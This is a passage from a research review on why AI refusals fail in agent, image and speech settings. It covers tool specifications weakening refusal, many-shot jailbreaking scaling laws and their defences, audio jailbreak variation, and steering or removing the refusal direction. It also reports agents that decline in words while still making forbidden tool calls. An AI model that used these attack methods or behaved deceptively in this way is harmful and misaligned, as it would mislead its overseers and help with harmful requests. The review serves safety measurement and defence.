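The effect of choosing actions step by step depended on where the goal appeared. Acting step by step made no difference when the goal appeared only in the user's message. When the goal was in the system prompt, the agent clearly refused in 73.3% of runs if it acted step by step and 83.3% if it planned the whole task in advance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a full plan makes the purpose of the task easier to recognise. The agent software also reworded the user's goal before passing it on, and leaving the goal unchanged raised clear refusals by 13.3 percentage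 points.

The experiment is too small to rank the components reliably, since the first drop in the table, for example, is only two runs out of 30. It does show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Chiang and colleagues moved the agent from imitation websites to real ones, clear refusals fell from 53.3% to 10%, but completed harmful tasks also fell, from 33.3% to 3.3%, because the real pages were harder to operate. A tester who counted only completed tasks would have concluded that the agent was safer on real websites.

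### Agent tests in 2026

GPT-4o is long out of date, but the gap between chat and agent tasks has appeared in other models. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has one of the cleanest comparisons because it kept the user's request the same in both settings. The agent setting added only a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and specifications of the available tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent.

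To find the cause, Pan and colleagues measured how far the model's activations lay along the refusal direction for each request. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the value was 0.927 in chat and 0.740 in the full agent setting. Adding chat text of about the same length instead lowered it only to 0.916, so length wasn't the main reason. Most of the decline came with the tool specifications, as it did in two other small open models.

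Developers usually write tool specifications in JSON, a structured format. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same information as plain text, Llama's value recovered to 0.885. When they kept the JSON format but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, the value stayed low, at 0.776, which suggests that the format mattered more than what the tools could do.

These measurements are of internal activity, but the effect on behaviour was less consistent. Pan and colleagues asked four models to judge whether a request was safe before acting on it, with the tool specifications either in JSON or in plain text. The harmful requests came from AgentHarm, a standard test of agents.

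| Model | Refusals with no safety check | With a check using JSON | With a check using plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

Llama refused far more often with plain text than with JSON, and Gemini modestly more often, but GPT-5.4-mini refused more often with JSON. JSON may therefore weaken refusals mainly in smaller open models. Without a safety check, Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini still refused only about 40% of harmful requests. Pan and colleagues didn't report how often these two models refused the same requests in chat, so their results show a problem with agents but not the size of any gap between chat and agent tasks.

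Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap in five open models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and agent versions. Their main measure is the share of requests a model refused in chat for which the matching agent run made a forbidden tool call. A low refusal rate in chat therefore doesn't by itself raise or lower a model's score.

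| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call as an agent, among requests refused in chat | The same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 4% |

The third column averages over neutral instructions, a safety reminder, and encouragement to use tools. A high refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict safe behaviour as an agent. Qwen3 and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but on the requests each had refused, Qwen3 made forbidden calls more than twice as often as Llama. Command R scored low partly because it seldom used tools. It used one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It used tools on 40% of harmless tasks, compared with 83% for Llama.

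Fixed rules decided whether a call was forbidden, and they wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless agent runs. With a safety reminder, the rates for Gemma and Command R came close to this false-alarm rate.

Differences in wording and chance variation could both inflate the gap. The agent versions name particular tools and the chat versions don't, so the wording changes along with the setting. Chance may also contribute. Suppose a model refuses each request 80% of the time in both settings. It would then comply as an agent with 20% of the requests it had refused in chat, even though the setting had no effect. Running the chat version twice would measure how often answers change by chance. Neither problem seems large enough to explain Qwen3's result, and Pan and colleagues' test used identical wording, so phrasing alone is unlikely to explain such gaps.

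### When a refusal isn't a refusal

A chat model can refuse just by saying so, but an agent can refuse in its text and still carry out the request through tool calls. Kumar and colleagues had seen agents apologise, decline and then carry out the next step anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for this in six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by comparing each agent's final message with its tool calls in the same run.

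All six models sometimes refused in words after attempting the forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such cases even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised. They didn't compare chat with agent tasks, but a tester who did so and read only the final message would record these runs as refusals and underestimate the gap between the two.

Testers can make the opposite mistake in chat. A model without tools that replies that it can't send an email may be describing its abilities rather than objecting to the request. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* counts such replies as refusals only if the model also objects to the harm. Counting all of them would make chat look safer than it is and exaggerate the gap.

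Cartagena and Teixeira also found that the system prompt had a large effect. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive, depending on whether the prompt urged caution, encouraged tool use or did neither. A measured gap therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and the same model could do much better or worse in another company's product.

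### From a gap to its cause

A well-matched paired test can show that a model refuses a request in one setting and complies in another. With further controls, it can also show which part of the input causes the difference. It can't show which part of the model's training caused it, because training is finished before the test begins.

Kumar and colleagues suspected that developers had done too little safety training in agent settings. They argued that refusal training tends to use short inputs and can't cover every task an agent might perform. Their explanation is a form of mismatched generalisation. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that training in tool use teaches a model to treat a tool specification as a cue to act. That is closer to competing objectives, because a useful skill works against refusal. Either explanation would account for the results in the tables above.

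Results on tools also conflict. Kumar and colleagues found that tools in an ordinary chat hardly affected refusals, and concluded that developers had already included tool use in their safety training. In the small open models that Pan and colleagues tested, tool specifications were the main source of trouble. Both findings could be correct if the developers trained their models differently, but outsiders seldom know enough about the training data to check.

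A third possibility is that the original request gets lost among tool outputs. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests this on agents that accept images, using only requests that each model had refused without tools. Repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. This supports the idea, but such a small reduction suggests that most of these failures had other causes.

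Experiments on models' internal activity give more direct evidence of the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found that activity along the refusal direction was lower in agent runs than in chat for four of their five models, and that low activity predicted forbidden tool calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its chat level eliminated between 13% and 90% of the forbidden calls, depending on the model. Most of the affected runs then made no tool call instead of a safer one. Pan and colleagues shifted Llama's activity away from the pattern that JSON produced, which raised refusals from 5.0% to 47.5%. Doubling the strength of the shift made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

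A weakened refusal signal is therefore part of the problem in several models, but these experiments don't establish why training left the signal weak in agent tasks. To show that relying on single-turn text in safety training caused a gap, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on different safety data and give each copy the same paired test.

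## The same meaning as text, image or speech, and what happens inside the model

Other software must convert pictures and speech before a language model can read them. A model may therefore refuse a typed request but answer the same request in a photograph or recording. The conversion may lose some of the meaning, or the meaning may reach the model without triggering a refusal. Behavioural tests can measure the difference in refusals, and measurements of the model's internal activity can help distinguish the two explanations.

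### How developers add images and sound to a language model

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To make it accept images, developers attach the encoder and projection layer, or projector, that Chakraborty and colleagues described. The encoder has usually already learned to interpret images, and the projector is often only two layers of artificial neurons. Together they turn an image into vectors that the language model processes like extra tokens in the prompt.

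Speech can enter in the same way, often through an encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper. Another design cuts the sound into short pieces and replaces each piece with a code from a fixed list. The language model then processes these codes like words. The speech model GLM-4-Voice uses 0.08-second pieces. A few systems also give the language model a written transcript.

Developers usually start from a language model that has already had safety training in text, because reusing a finished model costs much less than training a new one. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, built their own model using a typical procedure. They first froze the language model and trained only the projector on 558,000 images, then trained all the parts together on 665,000 example conversations about images. Standard datasets of this kind contain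 very little harmful material, so models trained on them get hardly any practice at refusing.

Developers could add safety examples at this stage, but harmful images and videos are harder to collect than harmful text. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), this is why most multimodal models inherit their refusals from the language model and get little safety training of their own. Converting the language model into a multimodal one may not preserve what those refusals depend on. Training on image conversations rewards the model for answering correctly about a picture of a gun, but doesn't require it to represent the picture in the same way as the word "gun".

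### Pictures and their captions

Xu and colleagues tested whether text refusals carried over to 20,531 images of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography. They asked three multimodal models to describe the harmful content of either an image or a caption that another model had written for it. They also gave the captions to the language models on which the three were built. The table shows how often each model avoided a harmful response when the subject was a gun.

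| Multimodal model | Caption, original language model | Caption, multimodal model | Image, multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |

After learning to process images, the models refused harmful text about as often as before, but they rarely refused harmful images. No model avoided a harmful response for more than 6% of the images in any category.

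These figures overstate the danger, because describing a photograph of a cigarette or a glass of wine does little harm. The captions may also have named the object more plainly than the pictures showed it. Still, the models behaved very differently with captions than with pictures, even though the instruction was the same.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer open models still rarely refuse unsafe images. D'Incà and colleagues asked five models from 2025 and 2026 to caption 5,000 unsafe images. Refusal rates ranged from 0.2% for Molmo2 to 22.9% for Qwen3.5. The study had no matching text requests, so it doesn't measure a gap between text and images.

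Refusal rates can also understate safety. On a set of harmful images paired with harmful instructions, Qwen3-VL refused 62.0% of the time, but a safety classifier rated 92.0% of its responses as safe. D'Incà and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as an apology, and a model can respond safely without one.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that become harmful only through the image, like HarmBench's question about the lock. In a pilot test, a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the danger and 53.3% of the time when the danger depended on the image. The table shows the paper's attack success rates for two models on HoliSafe, a benchmark that groups requests by where the harmful content lies.

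| What is openly harmful | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Both text and image | 27.1% | 41.3% |
| Text only | 33.3% | 52.2% |
| Neither, but the combination is harmful | 56.7% | 82.2% |
| Image only | 92.5% | 96.7% |

Both models failed far more often when only the image was openly harmful than when only the text was. Two older models that Xiao and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. The groups contain different requests, so these results don't compare the same request in both forms. Qwen3-VL also failed on a third of the requests in which only the text was openly harmful, so text refusals are less dependable than the pilot test suggested.

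All four models failed slightly less often when harmful text came with a harmful image than when it didn't. Unless this only reflects differences between the requests, the models detected some harm in the images but usually acted on it only when the text was harmful too.

### Harmful requests read aloud

Speech allows a closer comparison with text than images do because a synthetic voice can read exactly the same words. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 246 harmful requests from four existing datasets, both as text and as speech. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the typed requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones.

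The average gap is small, but it varies widely between models. LLaMA-Omni's rate rose from 9.6% in text to 58.9% in speech, while Qwen2-Audio's barely changed, from 6.9% to 7.3%. By the inequality in *The Alignment Curse*, LLaMA-Omni's 49.3-point gap means that δ, the divergence between its representations of speech and text, is at least 0.49. The model must therefore have represented the spoken and typed requests quite differently.

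Both of these models feed continuous vectors to the language model. Peng and colleagues argue that replacing sound with codes is safer, and cite GLM-4-Voice, which gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time in text and 19.5% in speech. Elsewhere they report 26.4% for speech, which would make the gap larger than average. Two other models that use codes, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave harmful answers much more often in text than in speech, apparently because they handled speech poorly. The evidence that codes are safer is therefore weak, and Qwen2-Audio shows that continuous vectors can work about as well.

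The choice of voice made little difference on average. Across male and female voices, three accents, three other speech synthesisers and recordings by six people, the average success rate stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%. Some models were more sensitive. A British accent halved SALMONN's rate, from 38.6% to 19.1%, while an Australian accent raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to 40.2%.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tests and distinguishes benchmarks of text requests read aloud from benchmarks that vary how the speech sounds. JALMBench and AJailBench both convert text requests and text jailbreaks into speech. AJailBench also varies properties such as pitch, speaking rate and accent to test whether a model responds differently to the same words.

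Feng and colleagues tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. Plain readings succeeded 7.1% of the time. When an attacker could try 20 versions of each request, varying the speaker's voice, manner and sometimes language, at least one version succeeded for 45.8% of the requests.

Much of this increase could come from the extra tries. If each attempt had an independent 7.1% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 77% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because models refuse some requests consistently, so 20 identical readings would have been a better control. But one comparison suggests that the voice and language also mattered. When the 20 versions differed only in how software had processed the recording, at least one succeeded for 22.3% of requests, about half as many as when the voice and language varied.

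### Refusing or failing to understand

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) sorted responses into refusals, off-topic replies and harmful answers to separate safe refusals from failures to understand. They translated JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests from English into four other European languages, then converted them into speech. They also measured how well each model solved spoken mathematics problems. The table shows six of their nine models, with results for harmful requests in a single language.

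| Model | Refused | Off topic | Harmful answer | Spoken mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.6% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 0.2% | 6.8% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 75.0% | 0.8% | 24.2% | 14.8% |
| SALMONN | 72.0% | 3.0% | 24.8% | 2.2% |
| Voxtral Small | 51.4% | 1.8% | 46.8% | 72.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, understood speech well and refused most harmful requests. Voxtral also understood speech well but gave harmful answers to almost half of these requests, so its problem was safety rather than comprehension.

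SALMONN's 72.0% refusal rate on harmful requests is much weaker evidence of safety, because it also refused 61.8% of the harmless requests and failed almost completely at transcribing speech. It could understand some speech, since it picked the right topic from seven options for 54% of spoken sentences. But a tester who saw only the 72.0% figure would overestimate how well it recognises harm.

Ceccatelli and colleagues then mixed two languages within each request, which made comprehension worse. When neither language was English, the share of harmless requests that models answered fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and the share that got off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Harmful answers to harmful requests still rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Worse comprehension alone should have made harmful answers rarer, so mixing the languages must also have weakened refusals.

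Ceccatelli and colleagues counted an empty reply as a refusal, although a model might also return nothing because it failed to process the recording. They used a language model to judge the responses and compared its judgments with people's. It rarely confused refusals with harmful answers, but it more often confused harmful answers with off-topic ones. The main results compare kinds of speech with one another, not with text, so they help to interpret the gap in JALMBench but aren't a second measurement of it.

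### Finding refusal in a model's activity

Behaviour alone can't reveal whether a model failed to recognise a danger or recognised it and answered anyway. To investigate this, researchers look at activations, the vectors that each layer of a network computes as it processes a prompt. They run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

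r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

Researchers then usually scale r to a length of 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). A new prompt with activations of (4, 7) has a value of 4 along this direction, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1. Activations in real models have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

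Researchers can measure where an input falls along the direction, which gives correlational evidence. They can also intervene by adding activity along the direction (steering) or removing it, then check whether the output changes.

The direction depends on which examples are averaged. If the harmful requests are commands and the harmless ones are questions, the direction will partly represent that difference in style. Having too few examples can also be a problem. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) compared harmful requests that a model had refused with ones it had answered. Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one of 520, so one side of its comparison was a single request.

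### Steering images and video with a direction from text

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction calculated only from text would work on images. They measured how far an image's activations lay along the direction, then pushed them further the same way. If a model already represented dangerous pictures as slightly closer to refusal, the push should turn that weak tendency into a refusal.

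Steering at most layers made models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But they also refused many safe images, up to 96.4% at one layer of Gemma 3. The activations for both safe and unsafe images lay towards refusal, so steering affected nearly all of them.

To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues fed each model randomly coloured images with no meaningful content and averaged the activations. They subtracted this average from each real image's activations and steered the model only if the result pointed towards refusal. The table shows refusal rates before and after steering with this correction.

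| Model | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, after | Safe images, after | Harmful videos, before | Harmful videos, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 28.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | – | – |

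The largest gain on video was 59.4 percentage points, for Qwen3-VL. The results for safe images are more informative about what the models had learned, because strong enough steering could make a model refuse everything. Steering changed responses to unsafe images far more than responses to safe ones, so the activations for the two kinds of image must already have differed along a direction that came from text. The video evidence is weaker because the main results include only harmful videos, so a high refusal rate could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

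The method worked less well in some cases. InternVL 3.5 still answered most requests about harmful videos. Qwen3.5 refused more often, but its accuracy on a general test of reasoning about images fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

Other evidence suggests that an image affects refusal regardless of what it shows. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the same prompts with and without a harmless image. In all 15 settings, the change the image caused in the model's activations overlapped with the refusal direction from text. A defence that treats this change and the refusal direction as independent could therefore confuse the presence of an image with harmful content.

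### Recognising a danger without refusing

Xiao and colleagues examined 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL to requests that were harmful only when combined with an image. In 37% of them, the model seemed to have missed the dangerous detail. In the other 63%, it responded to the detail without treating it as dangerous. For example, it might correctly identify a weapon and then give advice about handling it.

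They then compared pairs of inputs that had the same unsafe image and the same intent, but only one text in each pair stated the harm openly. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 represented the general meaning of both inputs similarly, but the representation of the input with the openly harmful text lay much further towards refusal. This fits the idea that the models' knowledge of what is dangerous extends to images, but refusal still depends on alarming words. It also agrees with the finding in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusals depended mainly on the text of a request.

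Xiao and colleagues also measured attention, which is how much a model draws on each part of its input. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of an image received 3.0% of the attention to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because models often divide an image into many more parts than there are words in a request. The models had also refused the harmful requests in the text cases but failed to refuse them in the image cases. Low attention may have caused these failures or only accompanied them.

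Steering provides stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues calculated the difference between models' activations on harmful text they refused and on risky combinations of image and text they answered. Adding this difference to the activations made the models more likely to refuse the risky combinations. At some layers, it had much less effect on harmless inputs.

They then refined the direction using 300 harmful examples with images and 217 harmless ones, without changing the model. On SIUO, a separate test using texts and images that look harmless on their own but have a harmful meaning together, Qwen3-VL's unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more. But because the refinement used examples with images, this experiment isolates the effect of text training less cleanly than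 the one by D'Incà and colleagues.

Qwen3-VL responded to the danger in 63% of its failures, which fits the idea that knowledge transfers but the trigger for using it doesn't. The other 37% fit less well, since the model may not have noticed the danger at all. In some models, most information about harm may be lost in the conversion. When Peng and colleagues plotted LLaMA-Omni's activations, harmful and harmless spoken requests formed a single cluster, although the typed versions were clearly separate. Such plots reduce thousands of numbers to two and can hide differences, but this one is consistent with the model's poor results in speech.

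Xu and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for images. In the layers where text refusals began, the activations for an image and its caption were less alike than their shared meaning would suggest. Adding the caption's average activations to the image's, especially in those layers, made models refuse more often. The refusal mechanism can therefore work while a model is processing an image, but the models may not have recognised the danger in the image itself, because the added activations also contained information from the caption.

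They also trained a model to represent images more like their captions, without any safety training on images. It avoided harmful responses for 30.8% of the gun images, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. The language model did so for 52.5% when given captions instead. Some of the improvement came from supplying a related text along with each image, but the model did better than a comparison model even without that text.

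The design of the encoder and projector can affect whether the model represents speech in the part of its internal space where text training taught it to refuse. Roh and colleagues compared Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, which use the same type of language model and related speech encoders. According to their analysis, Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses speech into a narrow region far from the boundary between refusing and answering that the model learned from text. Qwen2.5-Omni passes on the encoder's output with little change, which keeps its representations of speech closer to those of text.

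That explanation is plausible, but Roh and colleagues inferred it partly from how the two models responded to further training, and the models may differ in other ways. Baseline results in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) are consistent with the explanation. In the paper's behavioural test, Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful spoken requests and Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68%.

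### Information a model contains and information it uses

Foo and Lee's main experiment tested where refusals of spoken requests come from. They paired each of 588 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench with a harmless request on the same topic, and used a synthetic voice to read them all aloud. They then removed the refusal direction at different points in five audio models and measured the effect on the first word of the response. The first word is an early sign of whether the model will refuse, because refusals usually start differently from helpful answers.

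Before the intervention, Qwen2.5-Omni was about 940 times as likely to start a reply to a harmful request with a refusing word as with a complying one, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Removing the direction at a middle layer of the language model made a refusing word slightly less likely than a complying one. Removing the corresponding direction from the projector's output had almost no effect. Refusal therefore depended on activity inside the language model, which fits the idea that the audio model inherited it from text. The projector result covers only the directions that Foo and Lee tried, and refusal might depend on the audio input in a more complicated way.

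Removing a direction calculated from typed requests while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing one calculated from speech. In the reverse test, removing the speech direction while the model processed typed requests had 73% of the text direction's effect.

This is strong evidence that typed and spoken requests share a refusal mechanism in Qwen2.5-Omni. But every recording was a word-for-word reading of a text, so the model may have formed something like an internal transcript and then handled it as text. The result may not extend to photographs, which have no such transcript. Foo and Lee also ran this test only on Qwen2.5-Omni, the model whose design, according to Roh and colleagues, should keep speech close to text.

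The same experiment shows why correlational evidence isn't enough to establish what refusal depends on. At an early layer, activity along the refusal direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there had only about one-seventieth of the effect of removing it at the middle layer. A researcher who only measured activations might have wrongly concluded that refusal depended on the early-layer activity. However, later layers may compensate for a single removal, so a small effect doesn't prove that a layer plays no part.

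Interventions can mislead too. Foo and Lee generated their harmless requests from templates, but their harmful requests were worded more naturally. When they recalculated the direction using naturally worded harmless requests, removing it reduced the odds that the first word of the reply signaled a refusal by a factor of about 6, instead of about 1,200. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from the style of the requests rather than their harmfulness.

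Even a large change in the first word doesn't guarantee a change in the full response. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 49% for Voxtral, 10% for Ultravox and none for DeSTA2.5. The effect on the first word was similar in size across all four models. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with a stronger tendency to refuse, which may explain part of the difference.

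## How success grows with the number of examples in a long context

Long contexts allow finer measurement than paired tests because researchers can add examples of compliance a few at a time and record how a model's behaviour changes. They can use the resulting curve to estimate how many examples it takes to overcome refusal training, and whether more training would raise that number.

### Learning from examples in the input

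In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without further training. If a prompt contains pairs of English words and their French translations, the model will usually translate the next English word without being told to. Performance generally improves with more examples, so developers have good reason to strengthen this ability.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its context to overcome refusal training. The training makes compliance unlikely at first, but each example is further evidence that compliance is the pattern to continue. The model replies only once, so the risk doesn't compound over turns.

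*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) expresses this idea as a formula. As in Wolf and colleagues' theory, a model starts with a probability for each behaviour, called its prior, and updates it as it reads. Making a behaviour's prior much smaller therefore lengthens the attack only slightly. For example, if each example doubles the odds of compliance, cutting the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of examples needed for even odds from about ten to 20. To lengthen the attack further, training would have to change what the model has learned about the harmful behaviour, so that each example raised the odds by less.

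Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that includes refusal training. Tuning lowered the prior on harmful behaviour, but with enough examples that behaviour still came to dominate. They found similar results in small models trained from scratch on artificial data. Light supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, while preference optimisation also changed what the models had learned about each behaviour. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with a model's original training, to change what the model has learned.

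Across seven Llama and Gemma models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, and three formulas not based on Bayesian theory had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The Bayesian formula's fit therefore doesn't prove that language models are Bayesian learners, so Arora and colleagues don't claim that they are.

### The original measurements

One of those three formulas comes from Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), who first measured how the attack's success grows with the number of examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Newer models have long since replaced all five. On harmful requests in categories such as deception and discrimination, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest inputs, nearly 70,000 tokens.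 On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to get the undesirable answers from all five models.

For most of their analysis, Anil and colleagues used a more sensitive measure than the success rate. The negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer is

−ln P(harmful answer, given the examples and the request)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. A probability of 50% gives a value of 0.69, 1% gives 4.6, and certainty gives 0, so a lower value means a more likely answer. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes the values large. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 200 tokens, the negative log-likelihood of the whole answer is about 102. Researchers average the measure over many requests and often call it the loss.

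The loss can show changes that don't show up in a measured success rate. If examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000, a tester who samples 100 answers will probably see no harmful ones in either case, but the loss falls from 13.8 to 9.2.

Anil and colleagues found that the average loss followed a power law:

loss = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly the loss falls, and K is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with C determining its intercept and α its steepness. With K = 0, C = 8 and α = 0.5, the loss is 4 after four examples, 2 after 16 and 1 after 64.

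Several results suggested that the attack worked through ordinary in-context learning. Performance on harmless tasks, such as logic puzzles and trivia questions, followed the same kind of law. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful examples, as they do on many ordinary tasks. Examples from a single unrelated category of harm did not elicit deceptive answers, but examples from a wide range of other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. If the attack does rely on in-context learning, developers may find it hard to block without weakening a skill that users want.

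### What ordinary safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while a model went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores its answers. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, which made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples. They did not reduce the exponent α, so additional examples weakened the protection as quickly as before.

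On a curve with C = 8, α = 0.5 and no floor, 16 examples bring the loss down to 2. If training multiplies C by 4, to 32, reaching the same loss takes 256 examples, or 16 times as many, because the square root of n must now be 16. If each example uses 250 tokens, the attack grows from 4,000 tokens to 64,000.

The training therefore raises the number of examples an attack needs, but a longer context window, the maximum input a model accepts, can make room for them. Anil and colleagues note that the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. A model that was safe because 256 examples didn't fit could become unsafe when its developer extended the window, even with the same refusal training.

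The delay a developer gains depends on the slope, α. Multiplying C by m multiplies the required number of examples by m^(1/α), so with α = 0.25 the same fourfold increase in C would require 256 times as many examples. Anil and colleagues accept that this delay might be enough for a product with a limited context window, but they warn that other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again.

The power law is more favourable to developers than the Bayesian formula, because raising C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, while lowering a prior only adds a fixed number. The two formulas fit the available data about equally well, so relying on either to predict behaviour at lengths far beyond those tested would be unwise.

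Raising K would be more durable. If K were 3 for a one-word harmful answer, the probability of that answer could not exceed about 5%, however many examples the context held. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K during training.

### Training against the attack itself

Anil and colleagues tried adding many-shot attacks, paired with safe replies, to the training data. These attacks had up to ten examples, and the training used supervised fine-tuning and, on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, reinforcement learning. The intercept rose again and the slope barely changed. In the supervised experiment, they tested attacks of up to 30 examples, three times the maximum in training.

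Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B. They confirmed that the model's loss fell along a power law as examples accumulated, then tested two main defences. One was input sanitisation, in which the company hosting a model removes the special markers that label each speaker, so that examples inside a user's message look less like real conversation. The other was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, which mixed many-shot attacks and safe replies with ordinary conversations and number puzzles.

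The table shows how often the model replied appropriately to attacks with 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests. Each figure is the average of two judge models' verdicts.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
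| Insulting the user | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The second and third sets came from sources that Ackerman and Panickssery hadn't used for training, so the protection extended to new requests. Sanitisation worked well except against insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted partly because it failed to follow conversations with unfamiliar labels, so sanitisation might protect a stronger model less. Changing the labels did not protect Claude 2.0 in experiments by Anil and colleagues.

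Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, which Anil and colleagues had failed to do. On three of the four test sets, the fine-tuned model's loss no longer fell as the number of examples grew. On the first set it still fell, but half as steeply as with sanitisation alone.

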